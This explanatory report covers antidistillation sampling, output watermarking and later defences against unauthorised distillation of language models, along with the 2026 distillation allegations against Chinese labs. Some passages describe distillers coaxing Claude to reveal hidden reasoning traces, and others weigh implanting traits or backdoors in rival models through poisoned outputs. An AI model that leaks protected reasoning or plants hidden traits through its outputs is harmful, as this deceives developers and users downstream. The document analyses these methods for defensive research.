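# Antidistillation sampling and output watermarking as weapons against model distillers

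## What is distillation through an API, and how can a provider respond?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distill their own models to get smaller ones that cost less to run. A provider, the company that runs a teacher, usually sells access through an API, the interface that programs use to query a model. Customers can store the answers they buy and train their own models on them. A distiller is anyone who does this without permission in order to build a competing model.

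Providers respond mainly by finding and banning the accounts used for distillation. A newer idea is to change the model's answers. Antidistillation sampling picks the teacher's words so that a student trained on them performs worse. Watermarking biases the teacher's choice of words in a way that someone with a secret key can later detect in the text, and perhaps in the student. Both rely on the student learning features of the text that a human reader would not notice. If that works, a provider might also try to plant a behaviour in a competitor's model. This would not be a purely commercial matter if the competitor were a rival state's domestic developer.

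### How a student learns from stored answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it gives each token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. A standard formula turns the logits into the next-token distribution, meaning the probability of each possible next token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

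A distiller sends prompts to the API, saves the answers and fine-tunes a student on the pairs. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. For a prompt x and a saved answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training tries to lower a quantity known as the loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability. The loss is small when the student gives a high probability to each token that the teacher actually wrote, so lowering the loss and maximising those probabilities come to the same thing. The gradient of the loss records how the loss would change with each of the student's weights, the numbers that make up the network. Every training step nudges the weights against the gradient.

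Suppose the student has only three candidate tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0 and therefore probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the teacher generated the second token, the loss at that position is 1.41. The gradient at each logit is the student's probability for that token, minus one for the token in the saved answer, which gives 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. A step against the gradient raises the second logit and lowers the other two. If the student had already given the second token a probability of 0.99, the gradient at its logit would have been only −0.01. Training therefore changes the student most on tokens to which it gave a low probability, regardless of whether they were good choices.

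A company that distils its own model can train the student on the teacher's full probability distribution over tokens at each position. An API customer normally gets only one sampled token per position, so it has to collect more output to compensate. Because the provider controls the sampling, it can choose for its own purposes among tokens that would serve the reader about equally well.

Besides supplying saved text, a teacher model can set tasks and grade the student's attempts in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding its good attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards. Developers often combine RL with fine-tuning on saved text. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 went through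 fine-tuning, then RL, then fine-tuning and RL again, according to Vector Institute's *DeepSeek-R1*. A grade contains almost none of the teacher's wording, so a defence that relies on wording has little effect in the RL stages.

### Why distillers want the reasoning

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. The trace for a competition problem may run to thousands of tokens, each adding a term to the student model's training loss, even if the answer is a single number. More importantly, a student trained on the trace can imitate a worked solution, including its checks and abandoned attempts, instead of having to work out how to reach the answer.

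An undisputed case shows what distillation can achieve. When DeepSeek (2025) released R1, it also released six small models distilled from it, and rated the two largest on par with OpenAI's o1-mini. In its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic argues that distillers who capture a model's reasoning improve their own models on tasks well outside the ones they harvested. In its own experiments, Anthropic found large gains in areas such as coding and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns in the report had collected.

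So providers hide the traces. Claude's API returns a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted reference in place of the raw text. Anthropic says summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training, but how much less is uncertain, since a student model can learn from summaries too. Distillers have gone to some trouble to get the full traces. According to Anthropic, Alibaba attached a fixed prompt to its requests that made Claude write its reasoning in the visible answer. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek got Claude to convert the stored references back into full traces. Another lab, which Anthropic does not name, tried more than 12,000 extraction requests. The great majority failed, and the lab built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

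### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had made the accusation quoted in its title. On 8 September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies, called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Anthropic's own report that month named seven laboratories, with much larger counts than in February.

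| Company | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Among the six in the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May–July) | yes |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May–July) | yes |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) | yes |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | yes |
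| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | no |
| SenseTime | – | no count | no |
| StepFun | – | – | yes |

The September counts add up to roughly 190 million exchanges, but they cover different periods. DeepSeek's count is about eighty times its February one, and better detection could explain part of the increase. Also, not every exchange was a training example. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek were also passing their own customers' requests to Claude and serving the replies as their own, saving some of them for training. Most of Zhipu's traffic went into cleaning up reasoning text it had already collected.

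Older totals also cannot simply be added to the figures in the table. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives a total of 44.8 million for Anthropic's February and June disclosures, but the June part covers Alibaba from 22 April to 5 June, which overlaps with the period in the table. SCSP treats all such numbers as allegations by the provider. It adds that benchmark scores cannot separate what Chinese developers gained by distillation from what they gained by their own engineering.

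Anthropic based its February attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their platforms. It did not publish the underlying records. Its account of the MiniMax campaign is the most specific. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

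A distiller does not need an account with the provider. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. An altered answer given to a customer who had nothing to do with distillation could therefore end up in a student model's training data.

The advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies list twelve US models from which DeepSeek allegedly drew data "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) introduced on 7 August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released on 29 September 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*. Neither could have helped train R1 as first released, and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give.

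Perhaps the agencies meant "V3 models" to include later versions, since DeepSeek (2025) did not announce V3.2 until 1 December 2025. Even so, the window would be wrong. The error does not affect the claim about GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were both available before R1, but it makes the list poor evidence about R1 in particular.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained V3-Base, the model underneath R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. DeepSeek added that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. This account does not cover the data used in later fine-tuning, the stage at which a distiller would normally use a teacher's answers.

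### China's reply

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In April, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the US claims "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate* that Chinese models now come out very close in time to the leading American ones and that some are ahead in certain abilities. It attributed this to long-standing basic research and self-reliance, and claimed that many US companies have themselves distilled Chinese models.

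The day after the advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the allegations have "neither a factual nor a legal basis". It said that distillation is a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and that US companies' own research reports disclose heavy distillation of Chinese models. The ministry objected to security agencies taking up the commercial interests of a few firms, and it called the geographic restrictions in some US user agreements unfair terms that abuse a dominant position. It offered talks, but threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) added in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state newspaper *Global Times*, that the advisory came with no evidence.

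*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the July statement as a flat denial that Chinese companies distilled US models, made alongside the argument that everybody distils. Both claims can be true, but they answer different charges. The argument that distillation is common doesn't address the accusation about fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Beijing's complaint about unfair terms does engage with it, because much of the US case rests on breaches of terms that Beijing regards as illegitimate.

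The charge of double standards also depends on whether the developer of the distilled model gave permission. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, so an American company that distilled it broke no rule. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The ministry named no US company that had distilled a Chinese model without permission. The public record on whether these campaigns took place as described consists of detailed accusations from one side and a general denial from the other. The detail makes the accusations somewhat more credible, but outsiders cannot check most of it.

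### Degrading, marking and implanting

Providers respond to distillation mostly at the account level, by spotting unusual traffic, checking identities and sharing warnings with other companies. They can also change the model's answers. Anthropic wrote in February that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers, and the September advisory recommends subtly altering responses to suspected distillers.

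An altered answer can serve quite different ends.

| | Aim | Sign of success | Party affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade | Make the answer poor training data | A student trained on altered answers scores lower than one trained on unaltered answers, while the teacher stays about as accurate | The distiller; also honest customers, if answers get worse |
| Mark | Leave a trace that the provider can find later | A test on the student finds a bias that chance would rarely produce | The distiller, once the provider has a result to act on |
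| Implant | Give the student a trait of the provider's choosing | The student shows the trait after training and otherwise behaves normally | Everyone who uses the student |

Degrading outputs makes the distiller's student model worse. It works even if nobody ever identifies the distiller, and the provider can estimate the effect by training a student of its own. Marking outputs gives the provider evidence of distillation instead, though the student may be as good as it would have been without the marks. After R1 appeared, *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), by analysts at the University of Virginia's NSDPI, proposed a similar approach, which was to search the language of later models for traces of the data behind them. A watermark deliberately adds such a trace, so the provider knows what to look for.

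Implanting is meant to give the model a trait, which is a lasting disposition such as a preference, a habit or a weakness. The trait might show all the time or only when a particular input is present, in which case it is a backdoor. Implanting differs from marking in its purpose, which is to change what the model does for other people rather than to leave something for the provider to find. The two can overlap, since a harmless quirk that a provider planted to recognise its own outputs would be both a trait and a mark.

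Degrading and marking are published defences with measured results. It is not yet known whether a provider could implant a chosen trait in a real competitor's model solely through the answers the competitor collects. This may be possible, because the training formula moves the student toward whatever the teacher wrote. But a faint pattern might not survive the competitor's filtering, other training data and RL.

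The last column of the table also matters more for implanting than for the other two. Several of the accused companies release open weights, parameters that anyone may download, run and train further, so a trait meant for a rival state's model would also reach US companies that use it. China's Ministry of Commerce noted in July that nearly 200 US startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models.

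## How does antidistillation sampling work?

A provider that hides its reasoning traces from distillers also hides them from paying customers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., NeurIPS 2025) proposes a way to keep serving the full trace. The method aims to protect a particular task that the provider chooses.

Antidistillation sampling has two requirements. Non-distillability means that a student model trained on the altered traces performs worse than one trained on ordinary traces. Nominal utility means that the altered tokens stay probable under the teacher's own distribution, so that customers still get good answers. These requirements conflict, and the method trades one off against the other at every token.

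### One training step on one token

Let θ stand for a student's weights and c for the context, meaning the prompt and the tokens written so far. If the saved answer continues with token y, one step of fine-tuning moves the weights to

θ⁺ = θ + η ∇log p(y | c; θ)

where p is the student's probability, η is a small step size and ∇ marks a gradient with respect to the weights. The sign is a plus because the training loss is −log p, and training moves against its gradient.

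The provider is interested in how that same step changes the student's performance on the protected task. Let ℓ(θ) be the student's loss on a fixed set of worked solutions to that task. A high ℓ means that the student gives good solutions a low probability. For a small step, calculus gives the change as

ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇log p(y | c; θ)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. ∇ℓ is the direction in which the task loss rises fastest, and the gradient of log p is the direction in which training on y moves the weights. If the two directions broadly agree, the inner product, written Δ(y), is positive and training on y makes the student worse at the task.

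Suppose a student has just two weights, and ∇ℓ is (2, −1). Its task loss rises when the first weight grows and falls when the second one does. Three tokens could come next:

| Token | Direction in which training on it pushes the weights | Δ | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 0 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = −1 | The student improves |
| B | (−1, −2) | −1 × 2 + (−2) × (−1) = 0 | None |
| C | (1, 0) | 1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 2 | The student gets worse |

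With a step size of 0.01, training once on token C would raise the task loss by about 0.02. This increase is tiny, but a distiller's training set contains millions of tokens.

The average of Δ, weighted by the student's own probabilities, is always zero, because probabilities sum to one and a step that raises some of them must lower others. (In the example, this holds if the student gives A a probability of 0.5, and B and C 0.25 each.) So at any position where Δ isn't zero for every token, some tokens would help the student and others would hurt it. The open question is whether the teacher can use the harmful ones without spoiling its own answer.

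### The proxy student and the sampling rule

A provider can't compute Δ for the distiller's student, because it doesn't have that student's weights and may not know who the distiller is. Savani and colleagues instead compute it on a proxy student, a model that the provider owns and uses to estimate how training on a text would affect an unknown student. From here on, θ and p belong to the proxy. The training step in the derivation is hypothetical, so the proxy's weights don't change.

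The gradient of the task loss, ∇ℓ(θ), doesn't depend on which token comes next, so the provider computes it once and stores it as g. In the experiments, Savani and colleagues set aside 30% of a benchmark's training questions and had the teacher solve them. They computed g from the proxy's loss on those solutions, excluding the question text. Because g is computed only once, the set of solutions can be large.

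A language model normally samples at a temperature τ. Dividing the log-probabilities by τ makes the likeliest tokens even likelier when τ is below 1, and evens out the distribution when τ is above 1. Antidistillation sampling adds one term. If q is the teacher's probability, the new probability of token y is

P(y) = exp( log q(y | c) / τ + λΔ(y) ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and λ, which is zero or more, sets the strength. The step size η has disappeared because multiplying every Δ by the same constant has the same effect as changing λ. Savani and colleagues call the added term a penalty, which can be confusing next to a plus sign. It penalises text that is useful for distillation, so a token that would harm the student gets a bonus.

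Return to tokens A, B and C, and suppose that after temperature scaling the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With λ at 0.5, the rule multiplies each probability by exp(0.5 × Δ). This gives 0.303 for A, 0.300 for B and 0.544 for C. These add up to 1.147, and dividing by that total leaves about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47. The teacher's least likely token has become its most likely one. Other values of λ give the following:

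| λ | A (Δ = −1) | B (Δ = 0) | C (Δ = 2) | Average Δ of the sampled token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.93 |

At λ = 0 the teacher samples normally, and the average token helps the proxy a little. As λ grows, the teacher's own preferences count for less, and in the limit the rule picks the token that most harms the proxy. Choosing C over A doesn't matter to the reader if both are ways to begin the same sentence, but it gives the reader a wrong number if A is the right digit in a calculation and C is a wrong one. Δ doesn't measure whether a token is correct, so only the log q term keeps the text sensible.

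That term strongly limits changes where the teacher gives one token most of the probability. At the sampling temperature of 0.6 that Savani and colleagues used, a token with a teacher probability of 0.0001 needs a λΔ about 15 higher than that of a near-certain token to become equally likely. With a moderate λ, most changes should therefore fall where the teacher's probability was already spread over several tokens. The exponential form also gives the highest average Δ of all distributions that differ from the teacher's temperature-scaled one by the same amount, as measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another).

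λ has no natural scale, because the size of Δ depends on the proxy, the task and the way the loss is averaged. One of the sample traces that Savani and colleagues print, from a setting where the teacher scored 70.8%, used a λ of about 0.0036. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, matched the original models and data but give 0.107 as the value up to which the teacher keeps at least 70% accuracy, which is about thirty times higher. A provider would have to tune λ on its own system by measuring how much accuracy the teacher loses.

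### Replacing the gradients with two shifted copies

Applying this rule directly would be far too slow, because Δ(y) contains the gradient of log p(y), which is different for every candidate token. Vocabularies often hold more than 100,000 tokens, so the provider would need that many gradient computations for each token it generated.

The way out is that an inner product has the same value in either order. So far, Δ(y) has been the rate at which the task loss changes when training on y moves the weights. It is equally the rate at which log p(y) changes when the weights move along g. The second rate is easy to estimate: shift the weights slightly along g and see what happens to the probabilities. The provider saves two copies of the proxy, one shifted by +εg and the other by −εg, where ε is a small number, and estimates

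Δ(y) ≈ [ log p(y | c; θ + εg) − log p(y | c; θ − εg) ] / 2ε

The first copy is slightly worse at the task than the original proxy, and the second is slightly better. A token gets a bonus if the worse copy gives it a higher probability than the better copy does. Running each copy once on the text so far gives the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary, so two runs replace computing a separate gradient for each token.

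If the toy proxy's logits depend linearly on its two weights and ε is 0.1, the worse copy gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.449, 0.248 and 0.303, and the better copy gives them 0.549, 0.248 and 0.203. Dividing each token's probability under the worse copy by its probability under the better copy, taking the logarithm, and dividing by 2ε, or 0.2, recovers the values −1.00, 0.00 and 2.00, up to rounding.

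The full procedure is then short:

1. Before serving anyone, compute g on the protected task and save the two shifted copies of the proxy.
2. For each new token, run the teacher and both copies on the text so far.
3. Estimate Δ for the whole vocabulary from the two copies, add λΔ to the teacher's temperature-scaled log-probabilities, and draw a token.
4. Append the token and go back to step 2.

The paper's algorithm box compares one shifted copy of the proxy with the unshifted proxy, whereas its appendix and Savani and colleagues' conference slides use the two-sided version given here. Both versions require two runs of the proxy per token and have the same sign. The two-sided estimate is generally more accurate because the largest error terms on the two sides cancel.

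The value of ε must be large enough that the difference between the copies is not lost when rounded to the 16-bit numbers such models use, but small enough that the probabilities still change in proportion to the shift. Savani and colleagues compared the estimate with the exact derivative on Qwen2.5-3B and settled on an ε of 0.01. They also tried sampling with the exact derivative, which protected the traces about equally well but was about eight times slower, because they had to give up a fast attention routine that did not support the computation.

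In his talk *Antidistillation Sampling*, Kolter (2025) said that each token takes one run of the teacher and two of the proxy. Savani and colleagues used a proxy about half the teacher's size, so sampling took roughly twice as much computation as running the teacher alone. They also ran a proxy with 1.5 billion weights instead of 3 billion, which by the same arithmetic would reduce the extra computation to a little under half of the teacher's own. The extra computation is the same whatever the value of λ, so even a very mild alteration requires all of it.

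In this form, the rule requires the proxy and the teacher to share a vocabulary, because it adds the proxy's Δ to the teacher's log-probability for each token. The distiller's student can use a different vocabulary, since it is trained on text, which can be tokenized in any way.

### What the experiments found

The teacher in the main experiments was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The proxy was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. The student was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which comes from a different model family than the proxy, as a real distiller's student might. Savani and colleagues fine-tuned the student with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. They searched for the training settings that improved the student most on one of the tasks, so they did not deliberately weaken it.

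The tasks were three standard benchmarks: GSM8K (school-level arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition problems), and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects).

Any interference with sampling will make the teacher less accurate, and worse traces usually teach less. A drop in the student's score therefore proves little unless some equally costly but cruder interference does less damage. For this comparison, Savani and colleagues sampled ordinary traces at higher and higher temperatures. This adds noise and lowers the teacher's accuracy without aiming at the student. They then compared students whose teachers had ended up equally accurate. On GSM8K, the comparison came out as follows:

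| Teacher's accuracy | Student trained on altered traces | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| from 90% to 89% | from 65% to 56% | No effect on the student at the same cost |
| about 70% | below its score without any distillation | Same result only once the teacher is down to about 20% |

The first row is the most relevant to a business, since few providers would accept a large loss of accuracy. In that row, the teacher lost one point of accuracy and the student lost nine. Further teacher losses reduced the student's accuracy by less per point. Savani and colleagues' slides give a 30% fall for the student when the teacher falls 15%, and Libon and colleagues report about 40% for the student and 20% for the teacher. These numbers are approximate because the published curves are smoothed fits through the measured points.

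As the last row shows, altered traces pushed the student below its score without distillation only when the teacher's score was down to about 70%. With the teacher at 89%, a distiller would probably still gain from the altered traces, though less than from unaltered ones. The student's score without distillation is slightly assisted, since Savani and colleagues gave the untrained student a few worked examples in its prompt to show it the right answer format.

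The paper reports that student accuracy also fell on MMLU and MATH while the teacher lost relatively little, but the effect on MATH seems to have been much weaker. According to the slides, at a 5% loss for the teacher, the students lost about 10%, 20% and 3% on the three benchmarks. The text of the slides doesn't match the numbers to the benchmarks, but the remark "hard task, academic scale" suggests that the 3% belongs to MATH. If so, the method hurt students least on the task with the longest reasoning, the kind of material that distillers value most. A 3-billion-weight student may also have had little to gain on MATH, which would have left little for the method to take away.

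Savani and colleagues also checked that the damage came from the content of Δ. They randomly shuffled its values among the tokens and flipped some of the signs, which kept the size of the disturbance but destroyed the information in it. At the same teacher accuracy, the shuffled version did less harm to the student. In another test, the student's loss on the altered traces fell steadily during training, so it was learning them, while its loss on the protected task rose. A distiller who watched only the training loss would see nothing wrong. Testing the student on fresh problems would reveal the damage, but the distiller might blame the data, the settings or the student.

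Results on GSM8K were broadly similar when the teacher, proxy and student all came from the Qwen family or all came from the Llama family. Together with the results from the mixed setup, this is decent evidence that Δ carries over from one small model to another. In all of these experiments, the student was far smaller than the models that the accused companies sell.

Kolter said the method "kind of" works and called it "not a practical approach yet". He was talking about an early version in April 2025, and he used the setting where the teacher's accuracy is about 80% and the student's fell from 62% to about 45%. The later result, in which the student loses nine points of accuracy for one point of the teacher's, is a better trade-off, but the method still doubles the computation.

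### What a reader sees

The paper includes sample traces at several strengths. In the trace at 82% teacher accuracy, the model calculates how much more money a girl named Betty needs for a wallet. The reasoning is chatty and correct, except that the model starts one subtraction from 1000 before restarting it from 100. Near the end, it calls her "Stingy Betty" and inserts the word "beverage". A customer would probably find this odd but still use the answer.

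At about 71% accuracy, the oddities are obvious. Asked about a painter's monthly sales, the model begins with the name of a computer protocol and the word "fiber" repeated several times. It then declines to help with painting charges, on the grounds that its main role is to provide requests in that protocol. Next, it solves the problem cleanly and gets the right answer, 1,200. The paper also prints an ordinary trace beside it, sampled at a high temperature with about the same accuracy. The ordinary trace looks tidier, but it swaps the numbers of large and small paintings and gets 960 before a second attempt reaches 1,200.

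At 28%, the altered trace is mostly nonsense: rodents, alcohol, repeated Chinese characters and the name Raymond five times in a row. It still contains fragments of the correct calculation, and the final answer is right.

The sampling rule may explain why the damage comes in bursts. The teacher gives a stray word a tiny probability, so the word can be sampled only when its Δ is very large. Once sampled, it becomes part of the context for everything after it. After a passage about computer protocols, more text about protocols is the likely continuation. The log q term keeps each token plausible given the tokens before it, but it doesn't bring the text back to the subject.

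A teacher can write such traces and still get the answers right, probably partly because of how the answers are scored. Libon and colleagues, who followed the original procedure for scoring students, wait until the model has finished writing, then add a heading for the final answer and let the model write 32 more tokens. The sample traces from the teacher end with the same heading, so its accuracy was probably measured this way too. A model can pass such a test after pages of nonsense, as long as it can still work out the answer from the question and whatever useful steps remain.

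Accuracy therefore understates what customers lose. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) makes this criticism of antidistillation sampling, arguing that a defence should also be judged on whether its traces are fluent and usable. Providers show traces for customers who want to check the reasoning as well as get the final number, and these customers have little use for a trace that breaks off to talk about fiber.

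### What has to be true for it to work

The derivation covers one small training step on a single token, starting from the proxy's original weights. A real student takes thousands of steps, and as its weights change, so does the direction that raises its task loss, while g stays fixed. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that the small harms add up over a whole training run. In the experiments, they did add up for a 3-billion-weight student trained for four passes over a few thousand traces (5,231 for GSM8K).

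The provider also depends on the proxy resembling the distiller's student. The change from Qwen to Llama is a fair test of this, but those models are close in size and general design. A distiller may start from a much larger model that has already been trained extensively on reasoning. Such a student could already give good solutions a high probability, so the tokens that harm a small proxy might have little effect on it. A provider could test this on larger students of its own, but it would still be guessing about the distiller's student.

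The provider also has to guess which tasks to protect. In the experiments, the solutions behind g came from the same benchmark as the distiller's prompts and the final test, so the provider knew the task in advance. Real campaigns cover coding, tool use and much else. A provider can compute g on a broad mixture of tasks without extra computation per token, but a gradient averaged over many tasks may be a weak guide to any one of them. However, ℓ does not have to measure task performance. Xu, Robey and colleagues point out in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* that the provider can use any loss for ℓ, so the method can serve aims other than making a student worse.

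Finally, the results assume that the distiller trains on the text exactly as served. According to Libon and colleagues, the distiller in the original test sent each prompt once, kept every answer and did no filtering. Kolter himself expected that filters or further sampling could get around the method, and the repeated words in the sample traces would be an obvious target for a filter. The results also assume that the student gets no further training, but *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a subsequent round of RL repairs it.

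## Do degraded outputs still hurt a distiller who filters and retrains?

Antidistillation sampling roughly doubles the provider's computation and, at stronger settings, fills the teacher's reasoning with nonsense. Later methods mostly try to fix these two problems. Their designers paid less attention to how a distiller might respond to altered traces, such as by filtering them, requesting more, or training the student further with RL. Researchers have since tested these tactics against antidistillation sampling and found that much of its protection disappeared, although one experiment provides evidence to the contrary.

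### Building the defence into the teacher

Antidistillation sampling needs the proxy student at every token because it alters the teacher's probabilities during generation. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) alters the teacher in advance. It fine-tunes only the last layer, which produces the logits, to keep the teacher's text correct while increasing the KL divergence between its next-token distribution and those of several proxy students. The divergence objective applies only to reasoning tokens, so it leaves the final answer alone. The altered layer runs as fast as the original, and the provider can switch between the two.

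Li and colleagues report that with DOGe the teacher stayed as accurate as before or improved, while students trained on its answers did far worse. But DOGe is less targeted than antidistillation sampling. It favours tokens to which the proxy models assign low probability. Training on such tokens changes a student a lot, but the method doesn't steer that change towards harming performance on a particular task.

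The traces can also be hard to follow. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) give an example in which "savings account" is followed immediately by "vertical straight line". They add that retraining the last layer on a few benchmarks could make the teacher forget other skills.

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, by Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, also trains the defence in advance but aims for readable text. The teacher stays unchanged. A small added network, the adapter, takes the teacher's last internal state as input and adds a correction to the logits. The provider can scale this correction from zero to full strength without retraining.

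Dao and colleagues train the adapter by first moving a proxy student one trial step in the direction that makes it worse at predicting the teacher's trace. The adapter then learns to shift the teacher's probabilities towards the worsened proxy's, mainly where the proxy's predictions are uncertain. Two further terms in the training objective keep the result close to the teacher's normal predictions and to those of one of its middle layers. All of these comparisons cover only the most likely tokens, to keep stray words out of the text.

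The two aims, readable text and poor training data, often pull the adapter's weights in different directions. Call their gradients u and a. Training combines them as u + wa, where

w = max(0, κ − ⟨u, a⟩ / ‖a‖²)

and κ is a constant. Suppose κ is 1 and a is (1, 0). If u is (0.5, 1), it already goes half a unit in the direction of a, so w is 0.5. If u is (−0.5, 1), w rises to 1.5. The combined gradient is (1, 1) in both cases. The pressure against distillation therefore never falls below a set minimum, however hard the other terms push back.

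The adapter is much cheaper to run than antidistillation sampling. On one GPU, a batch of answers took 26 seconds from the bare teacher, 32 with the adapter and 89 with antidistillation sampling. On GSM8K, the adapter also did more damage to a Llama-3.2-3B student at the same teacher accuracy. Dao and colleagues then let the distiller discard the fifth of the traces that its untrained student found most improbable:

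| Teacher's accuracy | Student, adapter | Student, antidistillation sampling | Student after filtering, adapter | Student after filtering, antidistillation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 90% | 55.5% | 61.0% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| about 84% | 50.8% | 55.7% | 54.0% | 56.7% |
| about 79% | 47.3% | 50.4% | 51.8% | 50.0% |
| about 65% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 44.6% | 41.3% |

Filtering hardly helps the distiller in the first row, which is closest to what a provider might deploy. In the last row, filtering lets the distiller recover ten points against the adapter but less than three against antidistillation sampling.

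Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's accuracy less here than in the original results. Savani and colleagues' student fell to 56% when their teacher was at 89%, compared with 61% here at about the same teacher accuracy. The difference between the two teams' results for the same method is about as large as the difference between the two methods in this table.

Fluent text can still contain bad reasoning. In a blind audit of 100 traces, the reasoning was strictly valid in 36 of the 50 from the adapter and 31 of the 50 from antidistillation sampling, a difference that could easily be chance. The teacher may have made some of the errors anyway. But a customer who reads a trace to check an answer would probably spot nonsense more easily than a well-written mistake.

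### Editing finished traces

A provider can also leave the teacher unchanged and edit each trace after it is complete. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) instructed a second language model to make each trace less useful for training while preserving its meaning. In their best version, another model proposed many such instructions, and they scored each one by how much it lowered proxy students' accuracy.

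They also tried using gradients to choose the changes, by shifting each token's numerical representation in the direction that raises a proxy model's loss and then substituting the nearest real token. Rewriting by instruction worked much better. It reduced student accuracy by up to 61%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH.

The rise occurred because the rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, corrected the teacher's mistakes. It is far larger than the teacher, which had 7 billion weights. A company defending its best model has no better one to do the rewriting. The company would also have to run a second model over every trace, and customers would have to wait for the rewrite.

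Ma and colleagues tested some countermeasures. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces made the student even worse, as did a training method that gives more weight to a trace's key steps. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones. This is encouraging for a provider whose competitors train large models, though all three students had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

Hartman and colleagues' method, TARS, deletes sentences from a trace instead of rewriting them. It looks for "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of the trace. It finds them through attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text, by identifying the few sentences that some parts of the network keep returning to. TARS first removes anchors that express doubt, make a plan or check a result, and it never changes the problem statement or the final answer. A reader can usually follow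 a calculation without a sentence like "Wait, I made a mistake", but a student model may need such sentences to learn when to stop and check.

TARS needs no proxy student and leaves most of the teacher's text unchanged, whereas antidistillation sampling disturbs every token. To test whether students pick up the anchors, Hartman and colleagues compared how a teacher and a student rank the sentences of a trace by influence. On MATH, the rank correlation rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after. Students therefore seem to pick up the teacher's anchors, but most of the agreement existed before distillation.

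Student accuracy fell as TARS removed more sentences. The teacher's accuracy stayed the same, but only because TARS never edits the answer. Ratings of the traces by another language model give a better idea of the cost to customers (higher is better):

| Sentences removed, at most | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.62 | 4.89 |
| 5 | 4.34 | 4.68 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 3.12 |
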